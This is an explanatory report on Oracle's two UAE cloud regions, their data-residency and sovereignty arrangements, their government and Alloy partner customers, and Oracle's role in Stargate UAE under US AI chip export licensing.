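# Oracle's Dubai and Abu Dhabi cloud regions and its role in Stargate UAE

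## The Dubai and Abu Dhabi cloud regions, 2019 to 2022

Oracle, the American company best known for its database software, has two public cloud regions in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Dubai region opened in September 2020 and the Abu Dhabi region in November 2021. Oracle rents out computing power, storage, databases and AI services from both under the name Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI). Companies and government bodies use the regions mostly for business software, and since 2025 they have also been able to run large AI models there without sending data abroad. Oracle is also an operator, alongside OpenAI, of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building near Abu Dhabi. The two regions predate that project by several years.

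### Regions, availability domains and where data lies

Cloud customers rent computers over a network and usually choose where those computers are located. Oracle's *Regions and Availability Domains* defines a region as a localized geographic area and an availability domain as one or more data centres within it. Availability domains in the same region do not share power, cooling or an internal network, so a fire or a failed chiller in one should leave the others running. Oracle divides the hardware in each availability domain into three fault domains. Customers can spread their servers across these fault domains so that one broken machine or one round of maintenance does not stop them all.

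Dubai and Abu Dhabi each opened with a single availability domain and still had only one in November 2025. At that date, all of Oracle's other commercial regions also had one, except Ashburn, Chicago, Phoenix, Frankfurt and London, which had three. A single domain may contain several buildings, and Oracle's documentation does not give the number of data centres in either city.

Data residency rules require data to stay on machines inside a given country. A local cloud region lets a customer meet such a rule, but it does not determine who runs the machines. In a sovereign cloud, a state or local operator controls where the data is stored and who can access it, though providers use the term for quite different degrees of control. Oracle's sovereign regions in the European Union, for instance, are on a separate network, and a separate EU legal entity operates them.

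In August 2026 Oracle's *Public Cloud Regions* listed both Emirati regions as live and commercial, meaning that any customer can use them. Oracle uses the word "sovereignty" more loosely in its marketing. On its page for the Abu Dhabi region, it promised that data would stay in the UAE, "supporting local data regulations and data sovereignty", but keeping data in the country is data residency. Customers who want a local company in charge need a different product, such as Oracle Alloy, a version of OCI that a partner runs and sells under its own name.

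### From an applications data centre to two regions

On 7 February 2019, Oracle (2019) announced its first data centre in the UAE, an Abu Dhabi site separate from the two present cloud regions. It was for "public cloud applications services", meaning ready-made business software that Oracle hosts and customers use online. Etisalat was the telecom partner. Oracle had first announced the plan three years earlier, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle opens Abu Dhabi, UAE data center*. Arun Khehar, who ran Oracle's business applications in the Middle East and Africa, said that some local customers had to keep their data in the country for reasons including data governance.

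That September, Oracle (2019) promised 20 new full cloud regions worldwide by the end of 2020, including two in the UAE. Of the two UAE regions, only Dubai (me-dubai-1) opened on time, becoming available on 30 September 2020, according to Oracle's *New region in Dubai, UAE* (2020). Oracle (2020) announced it the next day, again with Etisalat as telecom partner, and called it the first of two.

The Abu Dhabi region (me-abudhabi-1) opened almost eleven months after the original deadline. Oracle's whole programme was running late. The company had planned to have 36 regions by the end of 2020, then moved that target to mid-2021. When Data Center Dynamics covered the Abu Dhabi opening, Oracle was aiming for 38 regions by the end of 2021.

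The Abu Dhabi region's opening date is somewhat confusing because Oracle marked the opening more than once. Oracle (2021) announced it on 9 November 2021. The technical notice that customers could use the region, Oracle's *New Region in Abu Dhabi, UAE* (2021), is dated 19 November. Oracle held the launch event online on 19 January 2022, with speakers including the UAE's minister of state for foreign trade and its head of cyber security. Alkesh Sharma, in *Oracle launches its Abu Dhabi cloud region*, reports that the region went live in November and officially launched in January.

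Accounts also differ on whether Dubai was Oracle's first or second site in the UAE. TechRadar called it the second data centre, while Data Center Dynamics called it the first cloud region. Both are right, since the 2019 facility hosted Oracle's own applications, and Dubai was the first place in the country where customers could rent the full range of OCI, including servers for running their own programs. Sharma's articles also distinguish data centres from cloud regions. *Oracle opens its first data centre in the Middle East*, from 2019, refers to Abu Dhabi, while his 2022 article names Jeddah, in Saudi Arabia, as Oracle's first cloud region in the Middle East. It is unclear whether the 2021 Abu Dhabi region shares a building with the 2019 facility.

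### What "second-generation" meant

Oracle sold the Dubai region as a "second-generation" cloud. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, had presented the idea at the company's conference in October 2018, in a speech Oracle publicized as *Larry Ellison Charts a Course for the Future of Cloud* (2018). He meant the name mainly as a criticism of competitors, but it also fit Oracle's own history. OCI dates from 2016, and Oracle still had an older cloud beside it at the time of the speech, as Data Center Knowledge's *Ellison Touts Hardware Barriers and Robots Guarding Oracle's Cloud* explained.

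He argued that a cloud provider needs control software to start customers' machines, connect them and keep them apart. In a first-generation cloud, that software runs on the same computer as the customer's programs and shares its processor and memory. Oracle concluded that this lets the provider see customers' data and may let a hostile customer reach the provider's controls. In the second-generation design, the customer's code and data sit on one computer and the control software sits on another, which has a different architecture.

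Oracle also moved the network controls off the server and onto a custom network card, which Oracle's *Isolated Network Virtualization* presents as a foundation of the company's cloud security. Cloud providers commonly use a program called a hypervisor to split one physical server into several virtual machines. In the older design, which kept the network controls on the server, an attacker who broke out of a virtual machine and took over the hypervisor could change the network settings and move on to other customers' servers. Oracle's *CISO Perspectives* argues that in the new design, even an attacker who controls the hypervisor cannot reconfigure the network, which limits how far the attack can spread.

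This is a sensible design, and the protection between customers follows fairly directly from it. The claim about Oracle's own staff is harder to assess. In the Dubai announcement, Oracle said that the design isolates customers "from Oracle personnel". The analyst firm Ovum went further in a paper that Oracle hosts, saying that Oracle cannot see customer data and cannot access it without the customer's permission and help. Ovum added that this answered foreign customers' worries about American agencies demanding data from American companies. But both were describing an architecture, and neither offered an audit of the Emirati regions. A customer that hands Oracle more of the work, such as managing a database, also relies on Oracle's procedures as well as on the separation of computers.

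### The case for two regions in one country

The Dubai region had one availability domain, so customers who wanted protection against losing it had to use another region. Oracle presented this as a strength. In the 2019 announcement, Don Johnson, who then led OCI, said that large customers needed regions far apart for disaster protection and compliance, and that "Multiple availability domains within a region will not address this issue." A flood or power grid failure can disable every data centre in a city, while a second region elsewhere in the country keeps running and still satisfies a residency rule.

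Oracle's technical documentation is less categorical. It recommends several domains in one region for "both high-availability and disaster recovery", and gives a plainer reason for opening with one, which is that Oracle wanted to enter new countries quickly. The two positions are consistent if they refer to disasters of different sizes. A second domain in Dubai would cover a fire in one data centre, but covering the loss of Dubai would take a second city. Johnson was right about the larger disaster, but for almost fourteen months, until Abu Dhabi opened, customers that had to keep their data in the UAE could not fail over to another OCI domain or region.

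How much data survives when a cloud region fails depends on how it is copied to the second region. Suppose a hypothetical customs database in Dubai handles 200 transactions a second, and its copy in Abu Dhabi runs five seconds behind. If the Dubai region fails without warning, customs could lose the last five seconds of records, up to 200 × 5 = 1,000 transactions. If staff then take ten minutes to switch users to Abu Dhabi, another 120,000 transactions are delayed, but traders can resubmit those. A planned switch loses no data because operators stop new entries and wait five seconds for the copy to catch up before moving users.

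Customs could close the gap by having Dubai confirm a transaction only once Abu Dhabi has stored it too. Every transaction would then wait for a round trip between the cities, and a broken link could hold up the database. Many systems instead let the second copy lag, which is called asynchronous copying. Oracle used this method when it added copying between regions to OCI Cache, a fast data store, in 2026, according to Oracle's *All Services*.

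Rented servers and their disks belong to one availability domain, and Oracle limits pay-as-you-go accounts to a single region unless the customer asks for more. A firm that rents a server in Dubai and does nothing further therefore gets no protection from the Abu Dhabi region.

For a customer that does set up both, the pair protects against the loss of a data centre, a local power failure or a flood in one city. Oracle says that its regions in general are on distinct power grids and in distinct natural disaster areas, but it gives no details for these two. A mistaken deletion reaches the copy five seconds later, so recovering the record requires a separate backup. An intruder who steals an administrator's password may be able to reach both cities, because user accounts and access rules in OCI apply across regions.

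Some events, such as a war or a national network failure, can hit both cities at once. Oracle includes "geopolitical considerations" in its review of each site, but two sites in one small country share most of their geopolitics, as the attacks of 2026 showed. A third copy in Frankfurt would survive such an event but might break the residency rule that led the customer to the UAE regions. Having two regions in one country doesn't resolve this conflict, so the customer or its regulator has to decide which risk is worse.

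### AI hardware and services today

The regions opened as general-purpose clouds, and AI capacity came later. Dubai received an early part of that capacity in October 2021, when Oracle added cluster networking, the fast links that let many servers work on one large calculation (Oracle, 2021). OCI Generative AI, the service through which customers use language models, reached Dubai on 25 April 2025, according to Oracle's *OCI Generative AI is available in the UAE East (Dubai) region* (2025). It reached Abu Dhabi on 5 May 2026, according to Oracle's *OCI Generative AI is now available in UAE Central (Abu Dhabi)* (2026).

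Abu Dhabi has newer chips than Dubai. Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss-120b* lists the hardware on which customers in each region can run that open-weight model. In Dubai, the model takes four Nvidia A100 chips with 40 gigabytes of memory each, a design from 2020. In Abu Dhabi, it runs on a single B200, from Nvidia's much more recent Blackwell generation. Since 1 June 2026, customers in Abu Dhabi have been able to rent B200s for OpenAI's open models in groups of one, two, four or eight, according to Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

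Dubai offers fewer models than Oracle's American regions. In June 2026 Oracle's *Generative AI Dedicated Cluster Shapes by Region* listed models from Cohere, Meta and OpenAI in Dubai, available only to customers that rented chips for their sole use. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were missing. Even if Gemini were offered there, data residency would be an obstacle, because Google hosts the model itself and requests leave Oracle's data centre. Dubai also lacked the programming interface for AI agents, according to Oracle's *Generative AI Models and Regions for Agentic API*.

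According to Oracle's *Generative AI* release notes, the company began offering two Cohere models on demand in Dubai around September 2026, so that customers could use them without renting whole chips. It also started to phase out the same option in Abu Dhabi and let customers there import GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Oracle's service documentation gives no total of installed AI chips for either region, so the amount of hardware is uncertain. On 24 November 2025 Oracle (2025) announced a "Supercluster" for the Abu Dhabi region, the first in the Middle East with Blackwell chips, and said that it "will be powered by more than 4,000" of them. Oracle has offered B200s in Abu Dhabi since June 2026, which confirms that Blackwell chips are in service there, but the largest cluster on offer has eight chips, which is not evidence that thousands are installed.

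## Government customers and locally run Oracle clouds, 2020 to 2026

When the Dubai region opened in 2020, Oracle named four customers, of which only Abu Dhabi Customs was a government body. The others were DP World, Dubai's state-owned ports and logistics company; DAMAC, a private property developer; and Tahaluf Al Emarat, an IT company that writes software for the public sector. *Oracle announces second cloud region in the UAE* (Bhat, 2021) named two more customers for the Abu Dhabi region, the federally owned Emirates Post Group and the property developer Emaar. The National also listed Mashreq, a private bank, among Oracle's clients that month.

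Oracle described what these customers run in only a few cases, most clearly for Abu Dhabi Customs. The agency's human resources director praised Oracle Cloud HCM, a program for managing staff, in Oracle's *The Future of Government Services*. Oracle also linked its cloud to the agency's wider aims, including trade and revenue, but described only the HR system. A DP World manager said on the same page that the company had run its whole back office with nobody at their desks. For Emirates Post, Bhat gave the purpose as "strategic business operations", which doesn't identify what it runs. Tahaluf's chief executive called OCI the right platform for building applications for his customers but didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether government bodies use OCI through Tahaluf.

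It is also unclear which of these systems run in the two regions. DAMAC was using Oracle's cloud before the Dubai region opened, and its chief information officer said only that a local data centre should speed up the work. Oracle had planned its separate Abu Dhabi site for ready-made applications, so the customs agency's HR software may have run there.

By 2023 Intelligent CIO Middle East had listed Khalifa University, First Abu Dhabi Bank and EHS (probably Emirates Health Services, a federal body) among Oracle's recent reference customers. The magazine reported that customers in the Middle East mostly adopted Oracle's business applications for accounting, purchasing and managing staff. The Emirati cases fit that pattern, and government bodies seem to have adopted Oracle's cloud mainly for office administration and turned to AI later.

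### New capacity in Abu Dhabi and in Microsoft's data centres

On 22 January 2025 Nick Redshaw, who led Oracle's cloud business in the UAE, said that the company was making "a 5X investment in the Abu Dhabi region" to meet strong demand. Nagraj reported in *Oracle boosts Abu Dhabi investment fivefold on AI and cloud demand* that Oracle did not disclose the amount. Redshaw also gave no baseline or time period, so outsiders cannot convert "5X" into dollars or chips. The Abu Dhabi Supercluster of November 2025 may have been part of the spending, but Oracle did not link the two. Oracle said that the cluster would support the emirate's plan to have the first "fully AI-native government" by 2027.

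Since October 2025, customers have also been able to use Oracle databases hosted in the UAE but outside Oracle's two cloud regions. Under Oracle Database@Azure, Oracle places its database services inside the data centres of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so programs in Azure can query an Oracle database without sending each request to another company's site. Oracle (2025) announced the service for both of Microsoft's UAE regions. Customers buy it through Microsoft and can count it towards their existing Azure spending commitments.

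Oracle named the Mohammed Bin Rashid Housing Establishment, a Dubai government housing agency, as the customer. The agency's director of digital transformation spoke of "digital housing governance" but did not describe a particular system. The arrangement can keep the agency's data in the UAE, but it makes the agency dependent on two American companies.

### Who runs the machines and who holds the keys

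Oracle has two main options for governments that want more control than a public region offers. A Dedicated Region is a complete OCI region inside the customer's own data centre. With Oracle Alloy, a partner company hosts the region and sells the service.

| | Public region | Dedicated Region | Oracle Alloy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Oracle's own or leased data centre | The customer's data centre, or one that a local host provides | The partner's data centre |
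| Daily operation | Oracle | Normally Oracle | The partner, with support and updates from Oracle |
| Encryption keys | Oracle by default, or the customer | Oracle or the customer, depending on the set-up | Depends on the set-up |
| Who may face a legal demand for data | Oracle and the customer | Oracle, the customer and any local host | The partner and the customer, and Oracle for any data it controls |

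Whoever holds the encryption keys can read the stored data. When Oracle and its partners announced their UAE projects, they did not say who would hold the keys, so that row of the table lists possibilities rather than confirmed arrangements.

### Dedicated Regions at e& and in the Abu Dhabi government

The telecom group e&, formerly Etisalat, has its own Dedicated Region. Oracle (2026) announced in February that e& was using it to run HR software for a workforce of 10,000. The software schedules interviews, screens candidates and matches them to jobs. Oracle said e& had chosen the arrangement to meet national data sovereignty requirements.

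Plans for a government version go back to 3 May 2023, when Oracle signed a framework agreement with Injazat, a technology company owned by G42. Cabral (2023), in *Abu Dhabi's Injazat and Oracle to build dedicated cloud region*, described the planned region as serving federal bodies and Abu Dhabi's public companies. According to G42's *Injazat and Oracle Partner to Accelerate Cloud Adoption*, the machines would be in Injazat's data centres and the users would include Abu Dhabi's local government bodies. The commitment was looser than the headlines suggested, as Redshaw said in G42's release that Oracle wanted "to explore a collaboration".

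Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, which leads the emirate's digital strategy, now uses Dedicated Regions on Core42's infrastructure. Core42 is another G42 company. The regions may have grown out of the Injazat plan, but this is unconfirmed. According to Nvidia, the rollout began in December 2024 and had reached 25 government entities and more than 15,000 daily users. The National (2025) covered the announcement on 14 October 2025.

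The work began with basic infrastructure and Oracle's applications for finance, staff and purchasing. The department then added 37 generative AI features, which match job candidates to posts, summarize performance reviews, check suppliers' qualifications and draft the text of financial reports. AI agents that carry out whole workflows are due in a later phase. Nvidia also wrote that compliance systems "process 77% of service queries instantly", but The National reported this as a future result, so it is safer to treat the figure as a target. The user numbers also come from a supplier, and neither company published an independent count.

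The strategy behind this work has a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) for the whole digital programme, and Oracle's share is unknown. Microsoft and Core42 are also large suppliers, with a multi-year agreement with the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement for a "sovereign cloud" able to handle more than 11 million digital interactions a day. Core42 has also brought in Solutions+, part of the state investor Mubadala's group, to lead Oracle work for an agreed set of customers, according to Channel Post MEA's *Core42 and Solutions+ Partner to Build Sovereign AI Infrastructure Across Mubadala Group*. Neither company named the customers.

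### du's National Hypercloud

The best-documented Alloy cloud in the UAE belongs to du, a telecom company. Gulf Business' *du to launch hyperscale cloud, sovereign AI services for govt, public sector* (2024) reported on 12 June 2024 that du planned to serve government and public sector bodies in Dubai and the Northern Emirates. The plan left out Abu Dhabi, where G42's companies were already Oracle's partners. du signed the deal at a Dubai government AI event and said it would run the services from its local data centre.

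The cloud, which du calls the National Hypercloud, went live about a year later. du (2025) announced the launch on 2 July 2025 and said the cloud offered more than 150 Oracle services. Oracle (2025) said the same day that it offered more than 200 and was also open to private organizations. Data Center Dynamics had reported a plan for more than 100. Customers can rent servers, databases and AI services from du without setting up an account in Oracle's public cloud.

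Dubai Taxi Company is the best-documented customer in public sources. It is the city's largest taxi operator, with more than 10,000 vehicles and about 45 per cent of the market, according to Middle East AI News' *du, Dubai Taxi sign sovereign cloud partnership*. It signed a memorandum with du at the GITEX technology fair in October 2025. On 27 July 2026, Dubai Taxi Company reported in *du Marks Major Milestone by Powering UAE's First Sovereign Cloud Platform* (2026) that its core systems had moved to the Hypercloud, and promised better performance, lower costs and "complete data sovereignty".

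The announcement did not name the core systems or give a figure for the savings. Some of Dubai Taxi Company's data may also remain elsewhere, since its 2025 annual report called it a "multi-cloud tenant" that keeps information on several platforms. The report predates the end of the move, so the company may have consolidated since, but its claim of complete sovereignty probably covers only the systems now with du. Dubai Taxi is also a listed company that du calls "government-linked", so its move does not show that Dubai's ministries or departments have done the same.

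On 3 April 2026 du (2026) announced that the UAE's Cyber Security Council had certified the Hypercloud for public and private use. The certification means more than a customer's praise because the council sets the country's cloud security rules. But the council already had ties to Oracle, which had agreed in 2023 to help it build its own IT infrastructure, as Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi* (2023) reported. Publishing the test results would help outsiders judge the certificate.

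The Hypercloud brand now covers more than Oracle's technology, so a new Hypercloud customer is not necessarily an Oracle customer. In May 2026 du launched a "National Hypercloud – Huawei Edition" for Chinese companies entering the UAE, according to w.media's *Du unveils UAE's cloud platform purpose-built for Chinese enterprises* (2026). In September, du and QuantumGate signed a memorandum of understanding to add quantum-resistant encryption to the Hypercloud. The Datatech Times described this as a deployment in its headline, *du and QuantumGate deploy post-quantum security on UAE Hypercloud* (2026).

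Oracle has a second Alloy partner in the UAE, e&. In September 2025, e& (2025) announced OneCloud, a cloud that its subsidiary e& enterprise would run from its own data centres. In October, Oracle (2025) described OneCloud as "launched" but said customers could use it from early 2026. Whether it met that date is unconfirmed.

### The Cloud First mandate

Dubai Taxi's announcement cited full compliance with "the UAE's Cloud First mandate". It is unclear which rule this means. The federal telecom regulator, then called the TRA, asked the public about a "cloud first strategy" in its undated *Public Consultation on Cloud Computing Policy and Guidelines*, but warned that the comments might not lead to formal decisions. In April 2024 the Ministry of Human Resources and Emiratisation (MoHRE) wrote of the government's "vision to fully transition to the federal cloud" as it moved more than 300 servers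 there. The regulator, now called the TDRA, runs that cloud. Both documents reflect an official preference for cloud computing, but neither requires a taxi company in Dubai to use it.

The rules on how to use the cloud are firmer. According to Pinsent Masons' *Security policy supports shift to cloud in the UAE*, the national cloud security policy binds government bodies, critical infrastructure operators and all cloud providers. Customers must know where their data is at every stage, commission independent tests of security controls, and make sure that providers "operate within acceptable legal jurisdiction(s)". The summary in the UAE Cyber Security Council's *National Cloud Security Policy* also requires providers to ensure "operational sovereignty", with on-site technical support for sovereign clouds, but does not define the term.

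### What "sovereign" covers

ESG Mena reports that Amazon's cloud business and e& sell a "Sovereign Launchpad" that runs in Amazon's public cloud region, and that e& manages the customers' security controls. According to The Law Reporters, sovereignty depends on whose law governs the data and which authorities can access it. Data in a UAE region can still come under another country's jurisdiction through backups, remote support or disaster recovery.

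Oracle is subject to the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to answer a valid order for data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. American prosecutors might, for example, obtain a warrant for a Dubai agency's files. If the files are in Oracle's public region and Oracle manages the keys, Oracle cannot refuse solely because they are stored in Dubai. If only the agency has the keys, Oracle may be able to hand over only encrypted files. If the files are on du's Alloy cloud, the prosecutors would have to show that Oracle controls them, perhaps through support access, or seek them from du, most likely through the Emirati authorities.

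Oracle's partners mostly emphasize where data is stored, which does not settle whether American authorities can obtain it under the CLOUD Act. In its launch announcement, du stressed that the country's digital assets would stay within its borders. A Deloitte executive working on the Abu Dhabi project said that sensitive government data "does not leave the emirate". The promise from e& that infrastructure, data and operations will all be "managed locally" is more relevant because it concerns who controls the data. The strongest assurance is still Ovum's general claim that Oracle has no access to customers' data without their help. If that were true for a given customer in the UAE, an American order to Oracle would yield little. Proving it would require an audit of the encryption keys and Oracle's support access.

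With Alloy, an Emirati company, du, runs the site and deals with the customer, so US authorities have a less direct legal route to the data. The UAE's own authorities can still make demands of du under local law, which a government customer may want but a private company might not.

Oracle still supports Alloy and supplies its new features, so du also depends on an American company for software it cannot easily replace. If the US government barred Oracle from serving du, the machines in du's data centre might keep running for a time, but du would lose Oracle's updates and its engineers' help when something broke.

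## Oracle's part in Stargate UAE and the chip export licences, 2025

The US government has more direct leverage over Stargate UAE than over du's cloud, because the cluster needs American AI chips, and throughout 2025 anyone shipping them to the UAE needed an export licence from the US Commerce Department. Oracle was among the American companies that received the first of those licences under President Trump. Oracle's role at the site is much less clear.

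### G42 and the announcements of May 2025

G42, the parent of Injazat and Core42, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). His roles make G42 hard to separate from the state, though it also has American shareholders. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a board seat, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

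On 15 May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the UAE and US governments announced plans for the UAE–US AI Campus, a ten-square-mile site with five gigawatts of data centres. G42 would build it and several American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department said the computing capacity was for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies).

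A week later, on 22 May, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside the campus, and expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. The official account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), names G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Nvidia would supply its Blackwell-based GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was a partner with no stated role. It was already working with OpenAI and Oracle on the original Stargate programme in the United States.

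G42 said it would pay for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). At that point the partners had not finalized anything beyond the first 200 megawatts. The developer is Khazna Data Centres, a G42 subsidiary (The National, 2026).

### What "operated by OpenAI and Oracle" could mean

Operating a data centre can mean keeping the power and cooling on, repairing servers, running the cloud software that assigns servers to users, or running the AI models. The obvious split would be for Oracle to run the machines and OpenAI to run the models. Larry Ellison's statement at the launch that Stargate "pairs Oracle's AI-optimised cloud with nation-scale sovereign infrastructure" suggests this, but he didn't say that Oracle's software would manage the whole cluster. OpenAI listed Oracle as a partner in *Introducing Stargate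 UAE* but didn't specify its role.

More is known about Oracle's role at the first American Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas. According to press reports quoted by the technology writer Siegler, Oracle was buying about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and leasing the computing power to OpenAI. Oracle's role there is a large financial commitment as well as a technical job, because it has to pay for the chips before it receives lease payments.

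The UAE arrangement may be different. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes the chips as "likely owned by G42 and used by OpenAI", which would mean Oracle neither owns nor uses them. Some evidence supports this. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first chip deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online, according to a TNW report that discussed G42's own licence. G42 had also argued publicly for the right to own advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

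David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the "vast majority" of advanced chips in the UAE would be "owned and operated by American cloud companies", according to a Bloomberg story carried as NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). This fits less well with G42 owning the chips at Stargate UAE but does not rule it out, because Sacks was talking about the whole country. Oracle may also own some of the chips, since Epoch AI itself notes that reported export agreements suggest "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year.

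Who pays whom depends on who owns the chips. If G42 owns them, OpenAI might rent capacity from G42, which might pay Oracle to run the machines. If Oracle owns them, OpenAI would probably rent from Oracle, as it does in Texas, and Oracle would pay G42 for space and power. Bloomberg called OpenAI an "anchor tenant" of the campus, which fits either arrangement. The partners announced no prices or contract terms.

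Oracle also does not mention the UAE in the opening pages of its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report for the year to May 2026. This is weak evidence, because those pages describe Oracle's products in general terms. A contract for Stargate UAE would be more likely to appear among Oracle's lease and purchase commitments, and perhaps only if it were large for Oracle. It is unconfirmed whether Oracle has disclosed the project in a securities filing.

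There is no known link between the cluster and Oracle's public regions in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. The partners mentioned neither region when they launched Stargate UAE, and Oracle did not mention Stargate when it announced its Abu Dhabi Supercluster that November. Ellison did promise that every government agency would be able to connect its data to the most advanced AI models. Some agencies keep data in Oracle's clouds, so linking those clouds to the cluster would make sense, but he did not describe such a link.

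### The chip framework and the first licences

The United States had restricted shipments of advanced AI chips to the Gulf since 2023, fearing that the chips would end up in China. The Biden administration slowed licence approvals while it drafted a global system that capped sales to many countries. Trump's Commerce Department dropped that system just before his May visit, but the older licence requirement stayed in force, as Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) explains.

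The bilateral framework announced during the visit, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership", was meant to restart chip shipments. According to Bloomberg, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. An earlier version of the plan had capped the total at about 100,000 a year. In return, the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it received. It had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion there over ten years, without breaking the sum down by project.

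The first licences came in October 2025, almost five months later. They covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies with facilities in the UAE, but none for G42. Oracle was the only customer that Bloomberg's sources named. An American official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

Bloomberg did not report which sites Oracle's chips were for. They could have been for Stargate UAE, but Oracle also needed chips for its Abu Dhabi region, where it announced the Supercluster the following month. The Supercluster alone would not have used up several billion dollars of licences. Epoch AI puts the cost of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion, and Reuters expected that phase to hold about 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today (2025). That is $76,000 a chip, including the building. At the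 same rate, the Supercluster's 4,000 or so chips would cost around $300 million. The rest could have been for Stargate UAE, other Oracle projects or other American companies.

### Why an American operator mattered

A few weeks after the May visit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". He said the connected cloud also had to come from an approved American operator. Oracle could plausibly meet both conditions, which may be partly why it is in the project, though the partners have not said so.

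The condition gives Washington an American company to hold responsible if chips go missing from a data hall near Abu Dhabi. The Commerce Department can demand the company's records, fine it and refuse its next licence application. The company has good reason to count the chips carefully because its worldwide business is at risk. The department can also refuse licences to an Emirati operator, but it has less power over that operator's staff and records.

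An American operator helps less if it has little control over the site. A company that owns the chips and decides who can use them is well placed to enforce American rules, but one that only maintains the servers for G42 may not know who the end customers are. Lutnick's test and Oracle's role therefore both depend on what "operate" means.

### The November approval and the 2026 rule change

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, named Oracle among the technology partners in his statement on the authorization (2025), but did not mention Oracle's duties.

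The allowance was too small to fill the first phase of Stargate UAE. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre. A January 2026 memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, so 35,000 would fill only 70 megawatts. The estimates may differ because Nvidia puts two Blackwell processors in each GB300 module, and either the module or the processor can count as a "chip".

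On either estimate, at least half of the 200 megawatts would still need chips. Xiao may have been counting on further approvals for G42 when he said that the first deliveries would bring the initial phase online. Oracle or another American licence holder could also have supplied the rest, which would split ownership of the cluster.

Even after the approval, the first batch of chips under the agreement did not reach the UAE until May 2026, according to Al Otaiba, cited in Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*.

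Two months later the licences became largely unnecessary. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, allows Oracle, OpenAI, six other American companies and the subsidiaries of all eight to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. UAE government agencies can also do so, but state-owned corporations do not automatically qualify.

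G42 and Core42 are also on the list, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. They are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies but have made no final decision, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by TNW. Oracle's approval has no expiry date. If G42 lost its access, Oracle could still import chips for facilities used by Oracle or another approved company, so having an American operator could become important again.

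### Diversion, remote access and the administration's reply

Critics of the deal worry that Chinese companies could gain use of the chips in two ways. The simpler one is diversion, in which someone resells the chips or ships them on. The other is remote access. For example, a Chinese company could use a subsidiary in a third country to rent several thousand chips in Abu Dhabi and train a model on them. Customs checks would not detect this because no hardware would cross a border.

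G42's history makes both concerns more pressing. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that Xiao had built close business ties with companies associated with the Chinese military, including Huawei. G42 says it has changed course. It cut ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor, and removed Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested.

Some of Trump's own officials had doubts too, telling Bloomberg that the May accord's security conditions were not detailed enough and that the United States had got too little for raising the annual limit to 500,000 chips. Sacks replied that Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East", whereas Biden's had pushed Gulf countries towards Chinese suppliers. His worry had some basis, since Huawei had been courting Emirati customers. But Huawei was offering only a few thousand older chips, plus remote access to better ones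 in China, and had made little progress by July 2025. Some officials concluded that it was not much of a competitor, which weakens the case for hurrying.

Under the framework, the UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion, and the two governments agreed to strengthen "Know-Your-Customer" checks, which establish who is really renting the computers. G42 says it has tight controls at its own data centres. According to Semafor, it screens customers, staff and visitors, bars Chinese nationals from working there, and keeps the computing systems physically separate from cameras and cooling equipment. It also monitors computing use for signs that a customer is training a very large model. Guards and locked halls help prevent theft, but customer checks and monitoring matter more for controlling remote access.

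G42 has gone further by offering to let American officials check that nobody is using its clusters in breach of export rules. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture" for this purpose. The plan may have been less settled than he suggested, because after a meeting in March the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department said in the same statement that G42's "Regulated Technology Environment", its controlled set-up for American chips, was already operational.

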